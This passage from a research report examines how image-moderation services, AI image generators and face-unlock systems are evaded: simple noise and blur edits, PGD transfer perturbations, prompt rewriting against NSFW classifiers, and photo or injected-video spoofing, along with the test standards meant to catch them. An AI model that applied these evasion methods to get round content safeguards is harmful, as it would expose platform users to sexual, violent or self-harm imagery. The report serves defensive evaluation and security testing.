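The factors multiply to about 0.81, even though the noise overwhelms the picture at full size. In the same model, a score of 0.6 allows noise with a standard deviation about 3.7 times the picture's.

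For each picture and each edit with adjustable strength, the researchers used the strongest tested setting that kept MS-SSIM at or above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise got 45.53% of the flagged pictures past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. Lowering the minimum increased the success rate.

Taking only the strongest setting can understate what an uploader could achieve. For example, a picture might pass with noise on 10% of its pixels but get flagged again at 15%, with both versions scoring above 0.6. The audit counts this as a failed evasion because it looks only at the 15% version, but the uploader could post the 10% version. A robustness curve should count a successful change anywhere within the budget. The reported rates also cover only one edit at a time, whereas an uploader can try blur after noise fails, or add a new random pattern of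 noise.

The same rates may also include pictures too distorted to be worth posting, because the researchers did not ask people whether they could still make out the content. MS-SSIM is a weak substitute for such a check. Its designers compared it with human ratings of 344 pictures degraded by two kinds of file compression, whose MS-SSIM scores ranged from about 0.7 to 1. A score of 0.6 falls outside that range, and the raters judged quality, not whether they could tell what a picture showed. By contrast, the Google team that built the 2023 benchmark of visible alterations looked at 50 examples of each alteration.

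MS-SSIM, a measure of image similarity, can't sensibly limit one-shot edits such as inversion and greyscale conversion. Inversion makes the covariance σxy negative, so the inverted image fails the comparison completely even though people can often recognise what it shows. MS-SSIM as published in 2003 works on greyscale pictures, so the score would not register the loss of colour when an image is converted to greyscale. The audit reports these edits without a similarity limit.

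### Harm categories

The rest of the audit used only OpenAI's service, which is free, and added two collections of images. The researchers submitted the 3,010 UnsafeBench images in the sexual, violence and self-harm categories, some of them harmless, and OpenAI flagged 704. They also submitted 11,605 memes from Hateful Memes, a collection that Meta published for research on hate speech, and OpenAI flagged 1,337. The table shows the share of flagged images on which the attack succeeded.

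| Edit | LSPD (912 flagged) | UnsafeBench (704) | Hateful Memes (1,337) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Reordered channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

An operator who knew only the figures for pornography would greatly underestimate how easily other flagged pictures get through. Reordering a picture's color channels worked about thirteen times as often on UnsafeBench as on LSPD, the pornography dataset. One possible reason is that explicit pornography scores far above OpenAI's decision threshold, while many of the other pictures only just exceed it. OpenAI returns its scores, so developers can check this on their own pictures.

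The results for memes are hard to interpret. OpenAI's service does not assess hate in pictures, so it must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The researchers excluded UnsafeBench's hateful images for this reason but kept the memes. Their figures therefore measure how stable those other flags are, not how well the service recognises edited hateful memes.

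Within UnsafeBench, flagged self-harm pictures were the easiest to get past moderation, on average across all the edits. Sexual pictures came next, and violent ones were the hardest at most of the similarity limits. The 704 flagged pictures are spread over the three categories, so at least one average comes from fewer than 240 pictures. A platform concerned about self-harm should still test that category separately, since an overall average could hide the weakness.

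### The weakest edit that works

The researchers also looked for the weakest graded edit that would get each flagged LSPD picture past OpenAI:

ε*(x, T) = the smallest tested intensity ε at which the service passes Tε(x),

where T is the type of edit and x the picture. This resembles the minimum perturbation, except that the search is restricted to one type of edit and a list of settings.

At some strength in the tested range, Gaussian noise got every flagged picture past moderation, and salt-and-pepper noise got 99.56% past. Gaussian blur succeeded on 89.14% and box blur, which averages the pixels in a square, on 85.96%. These figures include pictures regardless of how similar they remained to the originals, so the edits may have ruined some of them.

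For both kinds of noise, the median minimum intensity needed to get a picture past moderation was about 0.4 of the strongest setting tested. Some pictures passed after a very slight change, and others only near the top of the range. The paper describes many of the successful settings as low or moderate, but that description depends on the maximum strength the researchers chose to test. If they had tested noise up to twice as strong, the same median would have been about 0.2.

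The distributions also leave out pictures that never passed moderation, which makes blur look more effective than it is. About 14% of the flagged pictures stayed flagged under every box blur. If these were included, the median for box blur would be the value at the 58th percentile of the published distribution. A robustness curve avoids this problem by keeping such pictures in the denominator.

### Optimised changes against commercial detectors

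Random noise is an inefficient way to change a detector's score. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tried an optimised transfer attack on two other commercial detectors of sexual images, NSFW Check and Nyckel. They started with ten explicit pictures that both detectors had flagged, with average confidence above 98%. Using PGD on several public CLIP models, they moved each picture's embedding towards that of a doll or a teddy bear. They used ten such targets per picture, producing 100 altered pictures, each within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

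Neither detector flagged any of the 100. Both classified them as neutral, with average confidence of about 91%.

A change of 8 levels is very small by MS-SSIM. In a textured part of a picture where pixel values have a standard deviation of 30 levels, it would score about 0.97 if it were unrelated to the texture. The audit's salt-and-pepper noise had a far larger perturbation budget and still failed on more than half of the pictures at every service.

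The two results are not directly comparable, because they come from different services and the 100 altered pictures were made from only ten originals. They also involve different attackers. The audit's edits take no expertise, so its rates indicate what a casual uploader might manage, and a low rate is not evidence that a service is safe against someone who can run PGD.

Zhang and colleagues also submitted the pictures to three image generators and asked for a cartoon version. The generators had refused all ten originals but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered pictures, depending on the generator and whether the target was a doll or a teddy bear. The cartoons kept the explicit content. The researchers suspect that the request check relies on the picture's embedding, while the part of the system that draws the new picture follows the visible content.

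### Misses on unaltered pictures

Companies that run image generators also use classifiers to check their output. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (ACL, 2026), Xie, Xie and colleagues tested such classifiers on 36,000 unsafe images they generated. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

Many of these misses come from changes to harmless parts of the scene, which Xie and colleagues call context shifts. Most classifiers easily catch a nude person in an empty scene but may miss one in a group of dressed people. The researchers used these failures to train a language model that rewrites prompts, which made evasion up to six times as likely. With rewritten prompts, the chance of getting an unsafe image from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rose from zero to over 50%.

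The 4.1% to 36% figures are ordinary miss rates, not attack success rates. Nobody edited the missed pictures after they were generated, and the classifier had not caught an earlier version of any of them. The audit would therefore have excluded them all before its attack began. The figures also don't estimate how much a typical platform misses, because the researchers deliberately varied the scenes to find failures.

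An operator needs both quantities. If a service misses a share m of unsafe pictures as they are, and an edit gets a share a of the rest through, the uploader can succeed with

m + (1 − m) × a

of the pictures by trying the original first. For the audit's 1,000 pornographic pictures and salt-and-pepper noise with MS-SSIM of at least 0.6, this gives:

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
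| Passed unaltered | 38 | 15 | 88 |
| Passed only with noise | 438 | 312 | 277 |
| Total | 476 | 327 | 365 |

OpenAI has the lowest attack success rate of the three, but Google lets the fewest pictures through in total.

Measured success rates depend on who decides whether an image is unsafe. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) found that the success rates of earlier attacks on image generators, reported as up to roughly 30%, fell to near zero on current systems under strict criteria checked against human labels.

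### Layered moderation

*Old Tricks, New Models* recommends that platforms combine a commercial moderation service with other signals, test it regularly with realistic edits, and send uncertain or high-risk pictures to further automated checks or to people. The paper does not measure how much any of these steps would help.

The benefit of human review depends on what triggers it. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* describes reviewers checking a smaller subset of content after automatic flagging. According to AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*, customers can choose to trigger review when a label's confidence falls within a set range or by random sampling. The examples in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* send reviewers every picture with a label at 75% confidence or more, or a random 5% of all pictures.

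Reviewers would see an edited picture that no longer gets any label only if it were sampled. At a 5% sampling rate, a single such picture has a 95% chance of escaping review. If someone gets ten of them through, there is about a 40% chance that a reviewer sees at least one. Sampling is therefore more useful for catching repeat offenders and discovering that an edit has become popular than for stopping individual pictures.

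Failed attempts can also expose an uploader. OpenAI's guide suggests that platforms intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. At the audit's rates, someone who uploaded ten pornographic pictures with salt-and-pepper noise to a site using OpenAI's service could expect about six flags. But an attacker can avoid this by testing the edits privately first. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can do so through a model's programming interface or a private social media account.

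Zhang and colleagues doubt that the models themselves will soon become robust, because adaptive attacks have quickly broken most proposed defences. On 3 February 2026, they reported their findings to xAI, which runs the Grok assistant on the social network X. They offered to wait two months before publishing but received no reply.

*Old Tricks, New Models* does not report any response from OpenAI, Amazon or Google. OpenAI responded to a different finding in June 2026, when the security company Mindgard reported that a slightly modified prompt made ChatGPT generate violent and sexualised pictures. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), OpenAI added safeguards and stressed that it combines automated moderation with human review. Mindgard then found other ways around the new restrictions.

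## What consumer tests and real incidents show

The simplest attack on face unlock is to show the phone a printed photo of its owner. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports tests by Which?, a British consumer group. Since October 2022, its lab has tested 208 phones and unlocked 133 of them with a photo. Photos unlocked 53% of the phones tested in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

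The Dutch consumer association, the Consumentenbond, got a similar result. A photo unlocked 92 of the 133 phones that it had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale this July, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026).

| Test | Phones tested | Opened with a photo | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, since October 2022 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
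| Consumentenbond, June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

Speight describes Apple's Face ID and the 3D systems on some of Honor's "Pro" phones as much harder to trick, because they map the depth of the face. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also reject printed photos, although they use an ordinary camera, so a depth sensor isn't essential. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series passed the latest Which? tests, but the lab had unlocked phones from the previous S25 range. In the Dutch tests, Apple and Google were the only brands whose devices all passed. The phones that failed included a Samsung costing €1,250 and an Oppo costing €1,300.

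Most of the phone makers that answered Which? described face unlock as a convenience. Fairphone said its phones fall into the lowest of Android's biometric classes, so Android blocks face unlock in financial apps. Honor acknowledged that photos, videos and silicone masks can trick 2D systems. Motorola recommends a PIN, password or pattern for better protection. OnePlus said users must read a notice about the risks before turning the feature on. Oppo and the phone maker Nothing did not comment.

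Most British banking apps refuse the weaker kind of face unlock, which gives the convenience argument some force. But a thief who gets past the lock screen can read messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords for other services. Which? wants phones to warn users during setup that a photo may unlock them, and found 27 Motorola and OnePlus models that opened for a photo and didn't warn users adequately. Sandra Molenaar, who directs the Consumentenbond, goes further, saying phones should have good face recognition or none.

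### What a pass or a fail means

The 64% is a share of phone models, whereas an attack success rate is a share of attempts. A phone that opens for one photo in twenty and one that opens for every photo could both count as failures. Speight does not give the number of attempts, the lighting or the print quality. WeLiveSecurity (2019) also found that the Dutch report of that year gave few details about its method.

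A phone that passes a photo test can still be vulnerable. If ten independent attempts with a printed photo all fail to unlock it, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The phone may also accept a video or a mask.

The failure rates depend on which phones the testers choose, as Speight notes of the Which? figures. Suppose one maker's phones always pass and another's always fail. A lab that tests ten of each reports a failure rate of 50%. If it tests ten of the first and twenty of the second the next year, the rate rises to 67%, although no phone has got worse. In the Dutch test, Motorola, Oppo and Xiaomi's Redmi brand account for 53 of the 92 failures. The rise from 38% to 69% since 2019 may therefore partly reflect which makers released the most models. Neither figure estimates the share of phones in use that a photo would unlock.

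The number of iPhones among the 208 phones is also unclear. OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), an AI-generated summary, applies the 64% to Android phones alone, but Speight does not. If the total includes iPhones, the rate for Android is higher than 64%. The British and Dutch results may not be independent, because a news report quoted in *Smartphone Facial Recognition Test* (2019) says that the Consumentenbond ran its 2019 study with international partners, and such partners may share lab results.

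Despite these gaps, the tests show that a photo with no added perturbation can unlock many phones. A more robust face model would not help these phones pass, since only the sensor and liveness detection can stop a photo.

### Altered pornography on social media

Consumer tests show that a thief could fool face unlock, but they don't measure how often this happens. For image moderation, there is direct evidence that people with something to gain evade it. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million pictures posted on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. They found 4,353 pornographic advertisements with alterations that helped them evade detection.

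Their search tool first looked for text or a QR code, because such an advertiser has to include contact details. The advertiser also has to leave some of the explicit content recognisable, so the tool cut out each person and ran a classifier on the cut-outs. Finally, it kept only pictures that at least one of four existing detectors missed. In a test on 500 hand-labelled pictures, half of which were altered advertisements, the tool found 85% of the advertisements. Of the pictures it reported, 91% were altered advertisements, but this figure may not hold for the full search, where such advertisements were far rarer.

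The alterations were easy to see. Noise was the most common, found in 49% of the pictures, followed by covering parts of the body (35%), rotation (25%) and blur (19%). Many pictures combined several of these. Noise and blur also got pictures past commercial services in the 2026 audit.

The four detectors came from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and 35.6% of the pictures got past all of them. This figure is not an attack success rate, because the researchers had already excluded every picture that all four detectors caught. They also had not seen the originals, so they could not tell which pictures a detector would have missed even without the alterations.

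The alterations may not explain why every one of these pictures was online. Baidu's detector flagged 1,546 of the 4,353 pictures. Only 958 of the total came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged pictures were on Baidu's own forum. The forum evidently let through, at least for a while, pictures that the company's detector could catch.

Advertisers also produced altered pictures in bulk. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were variants of a single image. A campaign like this can continue even if platforms remove most of the variants and the accounts that post them. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had removed 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

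Such pictures may be much rarer elsewhere. They made up about 0.4% of the Weibo pictures, but a small search of Twitter found only six among 80,000. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise pornography.

### False video in identity checks

A thief with a stolen phone has to get past its built-in sensor, but someone taking a remote identity check, for instance to open a bank account, uses their own device and can replace the camera's feed with a video.

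The best-known case comes from ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public database of attacks on AI systems. Beginning in 2018, two people in China bought personal details and high-resolution face photos on the black market. They animated the photos so the faces blinked and moved, and fed the videos to a government tax service in place of live camera footage. The service accepted them, which let the pair issue fake invoices through a shell company.

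Shanghai prosecutors put the value of the pair's fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. MITRE records that the pair fraudulently collected $77 million, but the value of the invoices is not the same as the money the pair made.

MITRE (2023) calls the case an "adversarial attack" in a fact sheet, but its own account of the case includes no computed perturbation. The face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the fraudsters were using, so the system matched the face correctly but wrongly accepted the video feed as genuine.

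In another ATLAS case, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained fake driving licences with other people's details and photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie for the identity service ID.me. Again, the face match was correct but the document was forged. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), another AI-generated summary, describes a more recent case in which a man in Nanjing used AI face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

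It is hard to tell how common injected video is. For *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) compiled 2,812 sessions with injected video and 30,000 genuine ones to train a detector. This ratio does not measure prevalence. The round number of genuine sessions suggests the researchers selected them, and the Linux data contain 225 attacks but only nine genuine sessions. The detector uses the camera's responses to a website's requests to change its settings, not the picture. It scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session more than 90% of the time.

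The published growth rates come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Entrust (2025) reported that injection attacks rose by 40% in a year, and iProov (2026) reported a 741% rise on Apple's iOS devices during 2025. The scale of the iOS rise is hard to judge without the starting number of attacks, since a rise from 10 attacks to 84 would be 740%. The two figures also cover different devices and probably different customers, so they can't be combined into a trend.

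ATLAS also contains a newer case in which widely available face-swapping and virtual camera software got past an identity check. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's own security testers carried out the attack in a test environment. The case shows that the attack is feasible, but it was not a crime.

### Whether attackers use optimised perturbations

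Nothing in these incidents suggests that an attacker used a model's gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers typically rely on simple tactics instead.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database and found no reported incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined phishing websites that a security company's detector had been unsure about, some 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at a few of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

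Yuan and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for images. They searched the pictures they had identified for high-quality ones with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors, and found none. To check that their tool would have detected such pictures, they made 200 with the Carlini–Wagner attack on Yahoo's model. All 200 got past Yahoo's model, but the tool detected 196. They conclude that advertisers probably used a fixed set of alterations rather than gradients.

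That check rules out one explanation for the result, but the search could still have missed perturbed pictures for another reason. An advertiser on Tieba has to fool only whatever filter Tieba uses, and a perturbation computed for that filter might well fail against Google's or Clarifai's. The pictures also date from 2018.

The phishing evidence has a similar gap, because the researchers examined pages on which the detector was uncertain. An optimised attack can go past the decision threshold, as when the explicit pictures that Zhang and colleagues altered were classified as neutral with high confidence. A phishing page that fooled its detector as thoroughly would not have been among the 9,000.

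Incident databases are also weak evidence that perturbation attacks don't happen. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, could assemble only 32 AI security incidents, and the published accounts left out crucial information about the companies and their systems. A successful perturbation is especially unlikely to be recorded because the picture looks normal and raises no alarm. If a user reports it, a moderator will probably treat it as an ordinary classifier error. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could detect it.

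Later papers have not settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it cites earlier work for this and concerns network intrusion, where an attacker can change inputs much less freely than in images. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, which is optimisation without gradients.

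The optimised attacks on images in ATLAS were exercises. In one, Microsoft's security testers repeatedly altered a picture, with changes too small for people to notice, until a new product misclassified it. In another, MITRE's own team printed an optimised pattern that fooled a commercial face identification service. Raff and colleagues, who reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, object that academic demonstrations of this kind often leave unclear who would want to carry out the attack in real life.

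The effort an attack takes matters more to this debate than whether it is possible. The computation already takes little computing power, since Zhang and colleagues needed only public models and a standard method. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature. AI coding tools probably reduce that effort, but face-swapping software has also become easier to get, so more accessible technology does not necessarily favour perturbations over simpler attacks.

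Attackers have little reason to compute a perturbation when a printed photo unlocks the phone or random noise gets so many pictures past commercial moderation. The lack of known cases therefore partly reflects how well these simple methods still work, and it is poor evidence of what attackers would do if a system blocked those methods. To look for signs that attackers have switched to computed perturbations, a platform could take pictures that its model passed but users reported, blur them slightly, and run them through the model again. If the model then confidently flags many of them, someone may have been optimising pictures against it, although this check would miss perturbations designed to survive blur.

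## Official tests and what to measure before deployment

Phone makers that offer face unlock on Android have to measure how often it accepts a fake face, and the result helps decide which of three security classes the feature belongs to. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* describes the test. Both this test and the requirements of industry and government bodies concentrate on photos, videos and masks, so a developer who also wants to know about computed perturbations has to plan further tests.

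### Android's spoof test

The test covers printed photos, photos and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. For each type of artefact, the tester first finds the conditions in which it works best and then measures how often it succeeds in them:

1. The tester enrols a face in bright light, 20 to 80 cm from the phone.
2. They make the artefact from a high-quality photo or video of that person, taken under the same conditions.
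3. They hold it straight in front of the phone, then move it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees and record where the phone unlocks. They also vary the lighting and the form of the artefact.
4. The position that unlocks the phone most reliably becomes the calibrated position. If none works, the tester uses the one straight ahead.
5. The tester enrols at least ten different people and makes at least ten attempts on each from the calibrated position.

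The spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is

SAR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_E) / (U × E),

where E is the number of enrolled people, U the number of attempts on each, and Sᵢ the number of unlocks for person i. With ten people and ten attempts each, six unlocks give 6%.

Calibration keeps an average from hiding a weak spot. If a photo unlocks the phone 30% of the time at one angle and never at nine others, the average is 3%, but a thief who knows the angle succeeds 30% of the time. The artefact must also match the owner when liveness detection is switched off. Otherwise, a phone could look secure only because the print was poor.

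| Highest spoof acceptance rate | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of artefact together | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level A types | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Level B types | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Any single type | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The levels reflect how hard an attack is to prepare. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, uses the same labels. In its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), Level A includes printed photos, and Level B includes paper masks and videos of the owner.

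Class 1 face unlock can open the phone, but apps can't use it. A Class 1 phone may accept 30% of printed photos, and it asks for the PIN after three failures. If the attempts are independent, a thief with a photo gets in 66% of the time. A phone can therefore meet Android's rules and still fail a consumer group's photo test.

Even a Class 3 phone can have a serious weakness. Suppose a lab tests five Level A attack types and three Level B types, with 100 attempts each, and the phone rejects every attempt except 40 that use one Level B type, a video. The attack success rate is 5% overall and 13% for Level B, so the phone still qualifies for Class 3. A thief who used that video would have a 92% chance of unlocking the phone within five independent attempts. Android strongly recommends a 7% limit for each attack type in Class 3 but doesn't require it.

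The test mainly measures resistance to copies of the owner's face. As of May 2026, its stated scope excludes other attacks, such as LEDs and "patterns that act as main prints" (probably master prints, which match many people at once). Android does not mention adversarial glasses, but they also fall outside the test because they are not copies of the owner's face.

Android's reason is that nobody has yet shown such attacks to work against face unlock with depth sensing. It considers it plausible that they will work in the future and promises to revise the test if they do. But many Android phones have no depth sensor. Despite its gaps, the RealAI report on printed glasses is reason enough for a maker of camera-only phones to test such glasses now.

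### Where the 7% limit comes from

Google set the limit at 7% because that was about the spoof acceptance rate of most fingerprint systems, according to *Better Biometrics in Android P* (Mohan, 2018). Google therefore based the limit on what existing technology could do, not on how much risk an owner should accept. Mohan wrote that Google might lower it as sensors improved, but 7% is still the limit for the top class eight years later.

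A thief gets several attempts. If each has a 7% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.07)⁵ = 1 − 0.696, or about 30%.

Over twenty attempts, Android's upper limit, it is 77%.

Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* want a limit closer to 1%. Frances Zelazny, who runs Anonybit, called 7% "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec called the standard "laughably bad". Both work for biometrics vendors, so they may benefit if customers distrust the phone's own face unlock. Still, the arithmetic supports a lower limit, because at 1% per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed only 4.9% of the time. The current classes also give the same label to a phone at 7% and one below 1%, so buyers can't tell them apart.

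A 1% limit would require a larger test. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest true success rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 attempts, p is about 1%. For 100 attempts, Android's minimum for each type of artefact, it is about 3%. So even if a phone withstood all 100, its spoof acceptance rate could still be above 1%.

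### FIDO, ISO and NIST requirements

FIDO certifies the biometric component of a phone or other login device at four levels. Two levels allow a spoof acceptance rate of up to 15%, and two allow up to 7%. The lab chooses six Level A and eight Level B types of artefact, makes one of each for 15 people, and presents every artefact ten times, for 150 presentations per type and 2,100 in all. Every type has to meet the limit, so at 7% the system may accept no more than 10 of the 150. The phone that accepts one kind of video 40% of the time would fail if the lab tested that kind. For remote identity checks, FIDO has a separate certificate that also limits the rate across all types to 4%.

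The published rates from Android and FIDO tests are not directly comparable. Android leaves out presentations where the phone couldn't capture enough data to attempt a match, while FIDO counts them as failed attacks. If a phone unlocks for 6 of 100 presentations and captures too little data in 20, its rate is 7.5% (6 of 80) by Android's method and 6% by FIDO's. But one FIDO presentation can include several attempts, up to a limit the vendor sets, which can raise FIDO's rate.

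Luck can also help a system get certified, because FIDO compares the measured spoof rate directly with the limit. If the limit is 7%, a system whose true acceptance rate for one type of artefact is 10% would pass that part of the test about one time in nine, assuming independent presentations. FIDO is stricter about false acceptances of ordinary strangers, where the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit.

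FIDO tests only spoofing attacks that take little expertise. It puts silicone masks and 3D-printed faces in Level C, a harder category that the labs don't test, though Android's protocol includes 3D-printed masks. FIDO's list of face artefacts includes no computed perturbations. Patterned glasses would probably also belong in Level C, because designing them takes an expert.

FIDO and NIST both cite ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for this kind of test. It covers test methods and reporting but does not set a maximum spoof rate. For phones, iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* describes a companion standard that recommends at least six types of artefact, up from three. Both standards cover only attacks on the camera or other sensor, so a perturbation in an uploaded file is out of scope. Patterned glasses could be in scope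 if a lab chose to test them, because ISO's definition of a presentation attack includes anything shown to the sensor in order to interfere with the system.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sets requirements for logging in to government services online. It requires face recognition systems to detect presentation attacks and recommends a spoof acceptance rate below 7%. An earlier draft made detection optional and recommended a limit of 15%. In its comments on the draft, FaceTec asked for a limit of zero, which no finite test could confirm.

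NIST also limits repeated attempts, but not tightly. A system that meets its requirements for detecting presentation attacks may allow ten consecutive failures, then up to 90 more with a delay of at least 30 seconds before each. If each attempt is independent and has a 7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within the first ten attempts 52% of the time, and almost certainly within 100, though the extra 90 would take at least 45 minutes. NIST also allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device, such as the user's phone. This requirement stops a remote attacker who has only a photo, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the phone.

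| Requirement | Spoof acceptance limit | Test size per type of artefact | Computed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Class 3 | 7% overall, 40% for any one type | At least 10 people, 10 attempts each | Outside the stated scope |
| FIDO, login devices | 7% or 15% for every type | 15 people, 10 presentations each | None among the listed artefacts |
| FIDO, remote identity checks | 7% for every type, 4% overall | 15 people, 10 presentations each | None among the listed artefacts |
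| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | None | No fixed number | Files excluded, worn patterns possible |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | Below 7%, recommended | Refers to ISO | Not mentioned |

In remote identity checks, an attacker who injects a false feed can deliver a faint pixel perturbation to the software without printing or photographing it. FIDO only asks the vendor to document its protection against injection and the lab to check the document. Tests for injection are newer, and according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, the European specification CEN/TS 18099 is the only one in operation. ISO is developing an international standard based on it. The article mentions replayed recordings, emulated devices and manipulated programming interfaces, but not perturbations. Blocking injection would stop a perturbed feed, but a developer should also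 test what happens if one gets through.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike these test schemes, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers evasion attacks. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, attack method or maximum attack success rate.

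Article 15 does not apply to ordinary face unlock. The Act's 2024 list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as picking people out of a crowd, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Image moderation as such is not on the list either.

The duty is also not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed the deadline for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only delayed the demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, without fixing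 them.

The Android, FIDO, ISO and NIST tests cover only biometrics. For moderation, the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. It doesn't specify a test with altered images or a maximum evasion rate, so operators relying on it alone would have to choose their own test and limit.

### Testing the finished system

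A developer should test the whole system as customers will use it, with the same decision threshold. For face unlock, that means testing the actual phone, including its camera, alignment and liveness detection. Android's guidance is the same, because idealised conditions and different hardware can distort the results. For moderation, it means submitting files through the normal upload process and recording whether the platform publishes them, removes them or sends them to a reviewer.

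Testing the model separately is still useful. Suppose an attack fools the face model 60% of the time and liveness detection stops 90% of those attempts, which leaves a success rate of 6%. If the developer reports only the 6%, readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from liveness detection, and a later update that weakens liveness detection could let many more attacks through.

The first thing to measure is how often the system makes errors without any attack, since a phone that rejects everyone has a spoof acceptance rate of zero. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that ISO's 2023 revision introduced a measure that combines accepted spoofs with rejected genuine users. Another option is to hold one error rate constant and compare the other. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST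 evaluation* describes how NIST compared detectors by the share of attacks they missed when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine users, and by the share of genuine users they wrongly flagged when they missed 1% of attacks. A moderation team can similarly compare models at the share of harmless pictures it is willing to flag.

False acceptances of strangers are so rare that measuring them takes many people. FIDO calculates that a developer needs 550 people to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 50,000, the maximum Android allows. Those people form 150,975 pairs, and if no pair produces a false acceptance, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/150,975, or 0.002%. The pairs are not fully independent because each person appears in many of them, so when errors occur, FIDO estimates the uncertainty by resampling people as well as attempts.

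### Choosing the attacks

Robustness curves should start at a budget of zero, so that they include ordinary errors, and rise in small steps. For the ordinary face models in the 2020 benchmark, a curve that began at 8/255 would have missed almost the whole decline. The developer needs curves in several measures:

- the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms for computed changes to a file;
- the strength of the edit, together with a similarity score, for blur, noise and compression;
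- the area covered for glasses, stickers and other objects.

Face systems need separate curves for dodging and impersonation.

At each budget, an input counts as a failure if any attack within that budget succeeds. Suppose blur gets 12 of 100 flagged pictures past a filter, noise gets 15 past, and five of these pictures get past with either edit. Someone who tries each edit in turn gets 22 pictures through, so a developer who reports only the average success rate, 13.5%, would understate the risk.

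The tests should also include attackers with different access:

| Attacker | Face unlock | Image moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | Someone extracts the model from a phone | The platform uses an open model |
| Transfer from other models | Someone prints a pattern computed on public face models | Someone perturbs a file using public image models |
| Limited queries | The phone returns only "unlocked" or "not unlocked", until lockout | The service returns scores or decisions, within its rate limits |

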